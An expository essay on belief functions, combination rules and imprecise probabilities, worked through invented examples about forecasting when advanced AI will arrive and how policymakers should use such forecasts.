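Weights often come from an ordinary probability about a related question. *Decision Making with Belief Functions* (Jaffray and Wakker, 1994) gives the example of a shopkeeper predicting which television the last customer of the day will buy. He knows that 60% of customers own a cheap set, 30% a medium one and 10% an expensive one, and that people buy either the same class again or the next one up, but not how often they move up. So he puts a weight of 0.6 on {cheap, medium}, 0.3 on {medium, expensive} and 0.1 on {expensive}. His belief that the customer will buy a medium set is 0, because no customer is certain to buy one, and the plausibility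 of that purchase is 0.9.

Every belief function is a convex capacity, so the company in the AI example can use the Choquet integral to calculate lower values from its belief function. However, some convex capacities are not belief functions. The lower probabilities of the earlier forecaster with two models, one dividing its probability equally between A and B and the other between C and D, do not form a belief function either. Reproducing them would require a weight of −0.5 on {A, C, D}, and the theory does not allow negative weights.

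### Scenarios with several possible consequences

If D happens, the company may still not know whether it will gain or lose. Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice excludes such cases because it requires each state to determine the consequence of every action. Ghirardato (2001), in *Coping with ignorance*, drops this requirement. His decision maker knows that the listed states are too coarse, so an action can have several possible consequences in each state. He proves that such a decision maker, if they otherwise obey the standard axioms, behaves as if holding a belief function.

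Dekel and colleagues set out how the model works. The axioms give the person an ordinary additive probability for each listed state and a value for each set of consequences. A further axiom requires that the person like a set no more than its best member and no less than its worst. The value of a set is therefore

α × value of the worst member + (1 − α) × value of the best member,

where α measures pessimism and can differ from one set to another. The person multiplies these values by the probabilities of the states and adds the results.

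Suppose the company's project pays 100 in A, 40 in B and nothing in C, and either loses 200 or gains 500 in D. If the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.15, a complete pessimist (α = 1) values the project at 45 + 12 + 0 − 30 = 27, and a complete optimist values it at 45 + 12 + 0 + 75 = 132. The company got the same lower and upper values earlier by leaving the 0.15 uncommitted.

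Additivity fails only when the person moves from scenarios to consequences. The 0.15 is now assigned to the set {−200, 500}, so the belief that the company will lose money is 0 and the belief that it won't is 0.85. Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, show that the pessimist's value is the Choquet integral for this belief function. They give the example of an investor who assigns a probability to every economic and political development she can think of, but still has no single distribution for the returns on her shares because each development is compatible with several returns.

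A forecaster could reasonably reject some of the assumptions. The most important of these for AI forecasts is that D has an exact probability. The theorem makes beliefs about consequences non-additive but leaves beliefs about the listed states precise, so it doesn't help a forecaster who can't choose between 0.05 and 0.30 for D.

The person must also know which consequences are possible, so the model, like the Choquet integral, leaves out any loss that nobody has imagined. It takes the person's own picture of each action as given and provides no way to recover that picture from choices. Ghirardato himself calls this the model's important gap, as do Dekel and colleagues, who therefore doubt that the theory has testable implications.

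The model also compares sets of consequences without recording which hidden detail leads to which consequence. Suppose a treaty, a war and a financial crash could each bring about D. One project gains 500 after a treaty and loses 200 after a war or a crash. Another gains 500 after a treaty or a crash and loses 200 after a war. The second project is never worse and sometimes better, but both have the set {−200, 500} in D, so the model assigns them equal value. Jaffray and Wakker accept this kind of result as a consequence of making no judgement about the details. That seems tolerable while nobody can describe the details, but a forecaster who can name a treaty, a war and a crash should list them separately.

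Epstein and colleagues raise a related objection to the usual independence axiom, in a model where people choose menus of options for later use. Someone who knows that her scenarios leave out details, even if she can't say which, may want to mix two options, hoping that whatever ruins one won't ruin the other. The axiom rules out any gain from such a mix.

In an earlier version, *Coping With Ignorance* (1995), Ghirardato also studies what happens as unforeseen events become foreseen. If the person's perception is faithful to reality and grows steadily finer, she comes to resemble Savage's decision maker. In the AI example, replacing D with separate entries for a treaty, a war and a crash would leave one consequence in each, so α would no longer matter.

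### Combining two reports that conflict

Dempster also proposed a rule for combining bodies of evidence. As an invented example, suppose that the forecaster recognizes only A, B and C for now, without D, and receives two reports in 2028.

Staff at several developers report that AI is speeding up their research, so progress has not stalled. The forecaster finds this fairly reliable and puts 0.8 on {A, B}, leaving 0.2 on the whole list. A separate report shows that developers have cancelled most of their orders for new computing equipment, and concludes that AI better than top experts will not exist by the end of 2030. Only C fits that conclusion, so the forecaster puts 0.7 on {C} and leaves 0.3 on the whole list.

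To combine the reports, the forecaster multiplies each weight from one by each weight from the other and gives the product to the outcomes that the two sets share:

- {A, B} and the whole list share {A, B}, which gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- The whole list and {C} share {C}, which gets 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.
- The whole list and itself share the whole list, which gets 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.
- {A, B} and {C} share nothing, so 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 goes to the empty set.

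This last product, usually written K, measures the conflict. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining weights by 1 − K, which is 0.44, so that they sum to 1 again. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains the division with a sampling model in which each draw randomly determines whether each report applies. In 56 of every 100 draws, both reports apply and contradict each other, so those draws are discarded and redrawn. If both reports were completely reliable, every draw would be contradictory and none would be kept, which is why the rule gives no result when K is 1.

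Philippe Smets left the 0.56 on the empty set. In his transferable belief model, weight on a set moves to a smaller set when evidence excludes some of the outcomes, which gives the model its name. If evidence excludes all of them, the weight moves to the empty set. In *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (2013), Smets traces the decision to stop dividing out the conflict to a conversation with Lotfi Zadeh and Ronald Yager in an Acapulco restaurant in 1980. Yager's solution, as *FNBT* (2025) describes it, was to treat conflict as ignorance and assign its weight to the whole list of outcomes.

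| Set | Dempster's rule | Smets's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.545 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.318 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A, B or C, uncommitted | 0.136 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Empty set | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |

The belief that AI better than top experts will exist is above one half under Dempster's rule but 0.24 under Smets's rule. Under Smets's rule, more than half of the total weight supports none of the listed outcomes.

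With D back on the list, the staff reports fit A, B and D, because they indicate only that progress has not stalled. The cancelled orders count against A and B but fit C and D, since a government preparing to halt the largest training runs would also explain them. The forecaster therefore puts the 0.8 on {A, B, D} and the 0.7 on {C, D}. These sets share D, so the 0.56 goes to D and nothing goes to the empty set. The belief in D is 0.56, and the plausibility of "A or B" is only 0.30. Given the same two reports, a forecaster who had left D off the list and used Dempster's rule would have thought "A or B" more likely than not.

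### Weight on the empty set

Smets distinguishes two ways of listing the possibilities. One is to take a few statements, such as "AI better than top experts exists" and "its developers have released it", and list every combination of true and false. This list is complete, so weight on the empty set can only mean that the evidence contradicts itself. More often, people list the possibilities they can think of. Smets argues that the weight on the empty set is then the weight that the possibilities they missed would have received.

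The two reports support his claim. Smets's rule gives 0.56 to the empty set on the short list and to D on the longer one. The values match exactly because removing D from each set on the longer list gives the corresponding set on the short list.

A forecaster can also put weight on the empty set before any reports conflict, for example with 0.45 on {A}, 0.30 on {B}, 0.10 on {C} and 0.15 on the empty set. This is the fourth treatment of the missing 0.15, and it attaches that weight to no listed outcome. The belief in A and the plausibility of A are then both 0.45, because the 0.15 cannot later become support for A. If the 0.15 were on the whole list instead, the plausibility of A would be 0.60.

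Leaving weight on the empty set can make a forecaster less than certain of something they have just learned. Suppose a forecaster with the original weights, including 0.15 on the set of all four scenarios, learns that C is false. *About Updating* (2013) gives one rule for lists that may be incomplete and another for complete lists. The first moves the 0.10 on C to the empty set, which leaves a belief of only 0.90 in "A, B or D", even though ruling out C means one of these must be true. The second makes the same move and then divides the remaining weights by 0.90, which restores full belief in "A, B or D" but raises the plausibility of A from 0.60 to 0.67.

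Smets objects to that rise because he defines plausibility as the most support that A could ever receive, so learning something should not increase it. He concedes that critics can question the argument, since it depends on his definition. He attributes the missing 0.10 to the fact that belief measures justified support, and some of the forecaster's evidence supported an outcome that turned out to be impossible. This account of evidence is coherent, but it makes the numbers hard to use as a forecast, because someone who has established that one of three outcomes will happen should be willing to pay the full dollar for a ticket covering all three.

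For Smets, the belief in A fully states how strongly the evidence supports A. *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013) denies that the model is one of lower and upper probabilities. The weights reproduce the interval [0.45, 0.60], but in his view this does not mean that A has some probability between 0.45 and 0.60.

### Conflict as a warning

Fioretti builds on Smets's model by using conflicting evidence to measure the fear that something unimagined will happen. In ordinary probability theory, every event on the list has an opposite, so a forecaster can always form "none of the above". Fioretti does not allow this for incoming evidence. A witness can support A or B, but cannot testify for a catch-all. The weight of contradictory testimony can therefore go only to the empty set, and the weight there is the measure of that fear.

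Fioretti suggests that people start looking for new hypotheses once this weight passes some threshold. Sherlock Holmes has a low threshold, so small inconsistencies make him doubt the accepted story, while Dr Watson's is much higher. Fioretti acknowledges that researchers have estimated such thresholds only for particular experiments. No one has estimated one for AI forecasts, so we cannot tell whether 0.56 is alarming or ordinary.

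The search can involve redrawing the list as well as adding to it. In a passage Fioretti quotes, Shafer says that people make more assumptions and shorten the list so that their evidence combines into interesting conclusions, but relax assumptions and lengthen it to avoid too much conflict. In the two reports about AI, leaving out D allowed the cancelled orders to support C specifically, but it also created the conflict.

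But the example doesn't fit well with Fioretti's complaint that a residual event hides disturbing clues. With D on the list, the forecaster ended up with a belief of 0.56 in "something else". That is as clear a warning as 0.56 on the empty set, and people can also bet on D. His complaint applies better to a forecaster who keeps D on the list but reads each report as if only A, B and C were possible. The main use of the empty set may be to catch that mistake.

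Weight on the empty set also doesn't show what is missing, so someone still has to think of the government halt. *FNBT* criticises open-world methods in general for collecting all the conflict in one place and being unable to identify which outside possibilities have emerged.

### When the rules mislead

Zadeh's counterexample to Dempster's rule concerns a patient with two doctors. One gives meningitis a weight of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying its two weights gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Smets's rule instead leaves the 0.9999 on the empty set.

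Fioretti replies that Bayes' theorem would give an equally strange result unless the patient allowed for a mistake by one of the doctors. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the patient multiplies each doctor's weights by 0.9 and assigns the remaining 0.1 to the three diagnoses together. Dempster's rule then gives about 0.47 to meningitis, 0.47 to concussion, 0.01 to the tumour and 0.05 to the three together. This small allowance for error reduces the tumour from certainty to about 1%, because the original result depended on treating each doctor as infallible in ruling out the other's diagnosis.

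Fioretti also cites Rolf Haenni's reply that a patient can have meningitis and concussion at once. The doctors then need not contradict each other, and the puzzle came from a list of possible diagnoses that treated the diseases as mutually exclusive. The two AI reports likewise stopped conflicting once the list of outcomes included one that fitted both.

Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent. If two independent reports each put 0.8 on {A, B}, the rule raises the weight to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96. If one report repeats the other, the weight should stay at 0.8. This is a serious problem for AI forecasts, because many draw on the same few measurements. Lifland and colleagues, for example, relied partly on METR's report about Anthropic, so combining their forecast with that report would count some of the evidence twice. Thierry Denœux proposed a cautious rule that, according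 to *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026), does not require distinct sources. Under this rule, combining a body of evidence with itself leaves it unchanged.

Even without conflict, Dempster's rule can give stronger conclusions than the evidence supports. If Jaffray and Wakker's shopkeeper learns that the customer will not buy a cheap set, the rule moves the 0.6 on {cheap, medium} to {medium}, which raises the belief in a medium set from 0 to 0.6. This in effect assumes that the news is no evidence about which television the customer owns. But if owners of cheap sets nearly always buy cheap ones again, a customer who rejects them probably owns a better set and may well want an expensive one. Updating every member of the credal set allows for this and gives an interval of [0, 0.9] for a medium set, whereas Dempster's rule gives [0.6, 0.9].

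Smets's rule has its own difficulty when evidence accumulates. Weight that reaches the empty set stays there, because the empty set shares nothing with any other set. If each of the two AI reports gains a second, independent source of the same strength, the weight for {A, B} becomes 0.96 and the weight for {C} becomes 0.91. The conflict then rises from 0.56 to 0.87, even though opinion is split much as before. *An In-Depth Look at Information Fusion Rules* identifies this loss of information at high conflict as the rule's weakness. A fixed conflict threshold would also eventually flag almost any question that attracts enough disagreement.

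Conflict may come from a bad source. *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) notes that weight on the empty set usually indicates either conflict or an unknown outcome, but the size of the weight doesn't show which. The report of cancelled orders might be a false rumour. If its source withdrew it, the forecaster would go back to 0.8 on {A, B} with no conflict. Smets recommends reducing the influence of the least reliable evidence or removing it, but says that identifying that evidence takes information from outside the model. A forecaster could look at each source's record and check the underlying facts. If the staff reports and the report of cancelled orders are both accurate, a missing outcome becomes a much better explanation.

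A list of outcomes can also be incomplete when the evidence doesn't conflict. Before Strassen discovered a faster method in 1969, people believed the textbook method was the fastest way to multiply matrices. If all their evidence agreed with that, the weight on the empty set would have been zero. Conflict is a good reason to recheck a list, but low conflict is weak evidence that the list is complete. This matters for AI because forecasters who share assumptions and sources may agree with one another and all omit the same outcome.

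### Turning weights into bets

A person who has to bet at a single price needs a precise probability. Smets keeps belief and betting separate and converts the weights only when a decision requires it. The conversion divides the weight on each set equally among its members, so the betting probability of an outcome is the sum of

m(X) / (number of outcomes in X)

over every set X that contains the outcome. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) attributes the equal shares to the principle of insufficient reason, under which possibilities get equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another.

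In the AI example, dividing the 0.15 on the whole list equally gives each of the four scenarios 0.0375. The betting probabilities are then 0.4875 for A, 0.3375 for B, 0.1375 for C and 0.0375 for D. They sum to 1, and anyone can score them like any other precise forecast.

Smets's conversion first removes any weight on the empty set and rescales the rest. A forecaster who put the 0.15 outside the list would bet at 0.529 on A, 0.353 on B and 0.118 on C, the same as the forecaster who believed the list was complete and spread the 0.15 over it. The possibility of an unlisted outcome, which Smets and Fioretti deliberately preserved, therefore has no effect on the bets. Smets's weights and Dempster's likewise lead to identical betting probabilities for the two conflicting reports.

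Equal shares also depend on how the forecaster divides the list. If the forecaster splits D into "a government halt" and "anything else", with no new evidence about either, the 0.15 now covers five outcomes and each gets 0.03.

| Event | D as one entry | D as two entries | D as ten entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4875 | 0.48 | 0.462 |
| B | 0.3375 | 0.33 | 0.312 |
| C | 0.1375 | 0.13 | 0.112 |
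| D in total | 0.0375 | 0.06 | 0.115 |

Splitting D into two entries raises its betting probability by 60%, and splitting it into ten roughly triples it. Its belief and plausibility stay at 0 and 0.15 in both cases. Splitting D would also affect scores. If D happened, the logarithmic penalty would be 3.28 for a forecaster who listed it as one entry and 2.81 for a forecaster who listed it as two, although they had put the same weight on the same events.

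Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, model people whose probabilities depend on which events someone lists explicitly, and they suggest unforeseen contingencies as one interpretation. Tversky and Koehler's experiments show that many people respond this way, but there a longer description made the event seem better supported. Smets's conversion changes the probability of D even if the forecaster's view of the evidence has not changed. The forecaster could avoid this by choosing the shares deliberately, for example by giving D half of the 0.15 however many entries it has. But that requires a judgement about how likely D is, which the forecaster was unwilling to make when leaving the weight uncommitted.

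## Whether forecasts of advanced AI should be imprecise

Insurers and bookmakers also work with imperfect evidence, yet every day they make a judgement that a forecaster who leaves 0.15 of the probability uncommitted declines to make: they settle on a single number. In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) summarizes a series of online essays that defend declining to do so. He then concludes that people who want to do good impartially cannot justify preferring any action to any other, but a forecaster can accept his case for intervals without accepting that conclusion.

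### From ambiguous evidence to wide intervals

Suppose a forecaster needs a median for some quantity in a model of AI progress and hesitates between 40 and 50. Some considerations favour 40 and others favour 50. The forecaster can't say which are stronger, and trying to weigh them only turns up more on both sides.

DiGiovanni argues that any single choice would then be arbitrary. Even 45 would be, because choosing the midpoint assumes that the two sides balance exactly. He distinguishes this problem from discomfort with committing to a number, which a forecaster could overcome. Here the evidence gives no reason to pick one value over its neighbours, so he would keep the whole range from 40 to 50.

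The forecaster might still have a hunch that 43 is right, and hunches sometimes contain information that people can't put into words. He accepts this, but thinks a hunch justifies a precise probability only if the forecaster understands what drives the outcome or has learned from the results of many similar forecasts. Both conditions hold for everyday matters. People know roughly what a sandwich does to the body and have eaten thousands of them, so they can safely assign a tiny probability to dying from the next one.

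Nobody understands in any detail how the arrival of AI better than top experts would unfold, and nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of its effects against the outcome. Forecasters do get feedback on their predictions about weaker systems, such as how those systems will score on tests next year, but it is uncertain how far skill at those predictions carries over to more advanced AI.

The interval should therefore widen as the event becomes less like those people have forecast successfully. Intuition can still rule out many forecasts. He trusts his own sense that progress is too fast for 2060 to be a reasonable median for human-level AI, though he credits this to long study and wouldn't trust the same hunch in a newcomer. In the AI example, a forecaster who followed him might give C a narrower interval than D, because technologies have stalled before.

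### The exchange over AI 2027

He made the same argument in an online discussion of AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 with a numerical forecast. One of the scenario's authors agreed that nobody can estimate the model's parameters precisely and expected large disagreements about them to continue. The author still thought the work was valuable because it gave people a new framework for the question and showed the reasoning behind the forecast more clearly than an account without numbers would.

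He welcomed the openness about the model's structure, but worried that precise distributions would mislead readers if the author gave them only as illustrations. He argued that if beliefs about AI ought to be imprecise, an imprecise numerical forecast communicates them most clearly. He also suspected that the two of them meant different things by precision. A distribution over many decades may look modest even though it has an exact median.

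The two positions are easier to combine than the exchange suggests, since a modeller can put ranges into the same model. As an invented example, suppose the remaining research would take 12 to 20 years at today's pace and AI will speed it up by a factor of 2 to 4. The median arrival time is then between 12/4 = 3 and 20/2 = 10 years away. Fixing the amount of research at 16 years narrows the range to 4 to 8 years, and fixing the speedup at 3 narrows it to 4 to 6.7 years. Readers can still follow the reasoning, and can also see that the speedup is the larger source of imprecision.

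Another participant objected that he was arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about unprecedented events, since a range of probabilities is not a probability, just as a range of numbers is not a number. He denied this, because a forecaster with a credal set can still call one event more likely than another when every distribution in the set agrees. In the AI example, A is at least as probable as B in every distribution, although neither has a single probability.

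### Arbitrary points and arbitrary ends

If 0.52 is an arbitrary probability for A, the ends of [0.45, 0.60] seem arbitrary too, because the forecaster has no better reason for 0.45 than for 0.44. DiGiovanni grants this, since a vague state of belief has no sharp boundary and anyone who writes it down has to draw one. But he replies that giving a single number requires a further arbitrary choice, because the forecaster must also pick one value inside the interval when the evidence leaves open which to pick.

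The reply seems right, and it matters in practice. Suppose a company will invest if A's probability is above 0.50. Moving a single estimate from 0.52 to 0.48 reverses the advice, while moving the lower endpoint of an interval by the same amount only changes it from "invest" to no clear advice. Arbitrary endpoints therefore do less harm than arbitrary single estimates, but a forecaster who would rather not give advice can often avoid it by moving an endpoint slightly.

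One critic denies that the evidence is ever ambiguous in this way. The critic and DiGiovanni disagree about an example in which a forecaster has no idea whether a pause in AI development is more likely to raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. The forecaster gives some weight to the views of people who signed an open letter for a pause, and learns that the number of signatories has grown from 34,000 to 40,000. DiGiovanni thinks the forecaster should still have no idea, while the critic thinks the extra signatures should count as some evidence.

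Suppose the extra signatures are 1.05 times as likely if a pause would lower the risk. A precise forecaster at 0.50 moves to 0.512 and now thinks a pause is more likely to help than to harm. A forecaster with the interval [0.30, 0.70] moves to [0.31, 0.71] and still can't say which is more likely. Both have responded to the evidence, but it is too weak to settle the question for the second forecaster, whose interval still extends well to either side of 0.50.

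The critic's own opinion might waver in such a case. He would say this is because each additional moment of thought moves it further than 6,000 signatures do. That explanation is sensible, but it also suggests that he couldn't reliably tell a belief of 0.512 from one of 0.50.

Other critics point out that people eventually have to act and so must settle on something. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose isn't a reason for any particular choice. For example, a forecasting site that accepts only single numbers will get one from every participant, including those who have no basis for it.

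### How far a good record reaches

Superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments, give useful probabilities for wars and elections without listing every way these could go. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that precision requires understanding the mechanisms involved. DiGiovanni replies that wars and elections depend on human behaviour and social forces that forecasters know fairly well, and that the surprises are mostly variations on familiar ones. The arrival of a new kind of intelligence could involve different sorts of mechanisms.

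The critic who discussed the open letter objects that dice, politics and the distant future lie on one spectrum with no natural place to draw a line, and that political forecasters don't have a complete list of outcomes either. The critic also takes a sentence from the essays about the lack of direct evidence that superforecasters are calibrated about the far future, and shows that it remains true when "the far future" is replaced with "2027". Yet few people would reject every forecast for 2027.

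This is a good objection to a sharp cutoff, but the case for intervals doesn't depend on a cutoff. Politics in 2027 will resemble politics in 2025 in most respects, which is a reason for a narrow interval. The argument lacks a rule for turning distance from past cases into a width. Two forecasters who both accept it could give A intervals of width 0.05 and 0.40, and neither could show that the other had misapplied it.

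In *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, the blogger Violet Hour says that we should trust long-range forecasts only if forecasters are well calibrated on near-term questions, we know why they are, and distant events work in similar ways to near ones. People expect rain to wet the pavement next year partly because they know why it does so now. Violet Hour doubts that forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive meet this standard. The standard may be too strict, since nobody fully understands why superforecasters do well even on political questions.

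Violet Hour also imagines someone who sits down at a poker table without knowing the rules or even what a card game is. This person would do better to ask questions than to assign probabilities to a confused picture of the game. Similarly, someone working from a list of AI scenarios may improve their forecast more by finding out that a government halt is possible than by deciding between 0.45 and 0.50 for A.

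The critic also argues that precise hunches deserve trust because mathematicians often sense whether a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. But many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2 before OpenAI's proof of November 2026 showed that it is 9/4. One failure doesn't show that mathematicians' hunches are poor in general, but mathematicians get far more feedback on their hunches than AI forecasters do, and they were still wrong about a question they had studied for decades.

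Some defenders of precise probabilities argue that they lead to better decisions and predictions. DiGiovanni replies that this argument is circular because its standard for a better decision already assumes precise probabilities. His reply is weaker for forecasts than for decisions, since people can measure a forecast's accuracy without first agreeing on how to act. Experiments in which rounded forecasts scored worse are therefore relevant, at least for questions like those tested.

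### Unfinished thinking

Another critic treats an overlooked possibility as an unfinished calculation. A forecaster may know how much electricity the largest training runs need and how little spare capacity the grid has, but never have put the two facts together. On this view, the forecaster can estimate how much the answer will change with further thought and allow for that within a precise probability.

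The method needs two numbers. Let v be the distance between the current estimate and the level at which a decision would change, and let R be the expected squared change in the estimate from all further thought. Assume also that forecasters can't predict the direction in which they will change their minds, since otherwise they should change them now. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then gives

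probability that further thought reverses the decision ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R).

Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.52 and a company will invest if the probability is above 0.40, so v is 0.12. If past revisions suggest that further thought will move the estimate by about 0.04, R is 0.0016 and the chance of a reversal is at most 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If past revisions suggest a movement of 0.12, the upper limit is 50%, and the forecaster should keep thinking. The chess program Stockfish does something similar when it searches for longer because its preferred move keeps changing.

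The chess example makes the problem look easier than it is. In chess, every relevant fact is on the board and the rules determine every legal move, while an AI forecaster lacks both the relevant facts and a full list of possible outcomes. The critic accepts that the forecaster lacks facts and claims only to address unfinished reasoning.

Estimating R from past revisions also assumes that people tend to think of the most important considerations first. But as DiGiovanni points out, people may be more likely to think of hypotheses they find interesting. Forecasters with the same interests could therefore reach stable estimates while all overlooking the same thing. The formula is a useful guide to when to stop thinking, and someone with an interval could apply it to each end, but a stable estimate can still rest on poor evidence.

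### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga has a different objection, that people with imprecise beliefs can't choose sensibly. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), he considers someone who cares only about money and knows that they will be offered two bets on the same event, H, in quick succession, with no new evidence in between.

- The first bet loses $10 if H happens and wins $15 if it doesn't.
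- The second bet wins $15 if H happens and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 for certain, so it would be foolish to decline both. Someone who gives H a precise probability x expects to gain 15 − 25x from the first bet and 25x − 10 from the second. The first is attractive if x is below 0.6 and the second if x is above 0.4, so this person always wants at least one. But for someone with the interval [0.10, 0.80], the first bet's expected result ranges from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and the second's from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If imprecise beliefs make each bet optional, this person may decline both.

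The forecaster in the AI example has the same problem at other prices. Under Walley's rule, they would pay at most $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if A happens and at most $40 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. If a dealer offers the first ticket at $52 and then the second at $46, the forecaster turns down both, even though buying both would cost $98 and guarantee $100.

Elga argues that no rule for acting on intervals solves this problem acceptably. One candidate is to bet according to the midpoint. This turns [0.10, 0.80] into 0.45 and values a ticket that pays $100 at $45, which brings back the precision that the interval was meant to avoid. The rule does even worse in the AI example, where the midpoints for A, B, C and D are 0.525, 0.375, 0.175 and 0.075. These sum to 1.15, so someone who used them would pay $1.15 for a set of four tickets that returns at most $1.

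Another candidate rule narrows the interval after each choice. Declining the first bet would leave [0.60, 0.80], which makes the second attractive. Elga objects that a choice is not evidence: putting on a poncho shouldn't make anyone more confident of rain. He also rejects rules that require people to stick to a plan or to avoid bad sequences of choices. The second bet has the same possible gains and losses whether or not someone has already declined the first, so he thinks the same choices should be reasonable in both cases.

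Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may decline both bets. Elga finds this implausible but says he has no further argument against it. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler also defends imprecise beliefs against Elga in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*.

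Mahtani (2016) explains in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* how this kind of reply works for someone who judges every option by its worst expected result.

| First bet | Worst expected result of taking the second | Worst expected result of declining the second |
|---|---|---|
| Taken | gain of $5 | loss of $5 |
| Declined | loss of $7.50 | 0 |

This person will take the second bet if they took the first and decline it otherwise. Since they can work this out in advance, their first decision is a choice between $5 and nothing, so they take both bets. The same reasoning would lead the forecaster in the AI example to buy both tickets for $98.

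Mahtani does not think the reply succeeds. She argues that people with imprecise probabilities have unstable betting behaviour and so can't predict what they will do next. Without that prediction, taking the first bet looks risky again.

The debate resumed in July 2026, when Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used Elga's argument against DiGiovanni's. A commenter on Grilo's post suggested that the person offered the bets can, without predicting anything, take the first one, because doing so is enough to rule out declining both. Grilo objected that imprecise probabilities are supposed to make the first bet optional. The commenter replied that it is optional when it is the only bet on offer, but here the person knows that a second is coming.

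That answer seems sound, and it also applies to people who use forecasts. A ministry that judges each project separately by its worst case can reject two projects that together would have left it better off whatever happened. It can avoid this by judging related projects together.

### One wide distribution

The philosopher Toby Ord also thinks we know little about when advanced AI will arrive, but he uses a single probability distribution. In March 2026 he argued that most people should have broad timelines for AI rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and many of them already have wide distributions. Ord's median date for the arrival of AI that transforms the world is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it is between 3 and 100 years away.

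He also described Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its most likely year was 2028, but the chance of such AI by then was only 27%. By November, Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The earlier distribution may have been reasonable, but the rapid change shows that even a wide distribution over dates can give a fragile probability for any particular date.

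An advantage of Ord's approach is that it leads to a definite choice. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving sooner. If early arrival would make the book useless, its expected value is 80% of what it would be without that risk. Ord would therefore choose the book over a quicker project worth 70% of that same amount. For a forecaster who put the chance of early arrival anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50, the book's figure would lie anywhere from 50% to 90%, so it could be worth more or less than the quicker project.

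Ord thinks that people could do a lot worse than to average the distributions of three experts who disagree. Suppose the three give probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 that some kind of AI will exist by a certain date. With equal weights the average is 0.40, and with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is 0.49. By DiGiovanni's argument, we need a reason to prefer one set of weights, and without one we should give the interval [0.1, 0.7]. But switching between these two sets of weights changes the average by only 0.09, and a reader who has to act may well prefer that much arbitrariness to an interval of width 0.6.

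Ord warns that broad uncertainty doesn't justify a minister planning for whichever date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. An interval makes this mistake easier, because a minister can pick one end and truthfully say that the forecaster considers it acceptable. A forecaster who publishes an interval should therefore explain that plans must account for all of it.

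### Keeping the number out of policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They accept such forecasts as research, and they think forecasts of AI's test results or economic effects can be useful for policy. They reason that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that nobody can justify any particular extinction probability.

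Critics of precise forecasts argue that past cases don't help much, because neither the extinction of animals nor the industrial revolution is good evidence about whether people will lose control of AI. There is also no theory to rely on, as there is for asteroids, where researchers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median forecasting expert gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasting experts gave almost zero.

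Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whom to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and a trillion for the Brier score.

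Those figures depend heavily on the two forecasters answering different sets of questions. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough for the logarithmic score. That is still far more than anyone has answered, and skill at forecasting ordinary rare events might not carry over to extinction.

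Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people will make claims about the future anyway and that numbers make those claims clearer. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the magazine Foreign Policy wrote that Moscow "probably won't" move on Ukraine, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". The forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. The example shows that numbers are a good way to express a change of mind, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't object to forecasts of that kind.

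Hickman gives a better example, partly by accident. One person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it did. The second already thinks it has an 80% chance, and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

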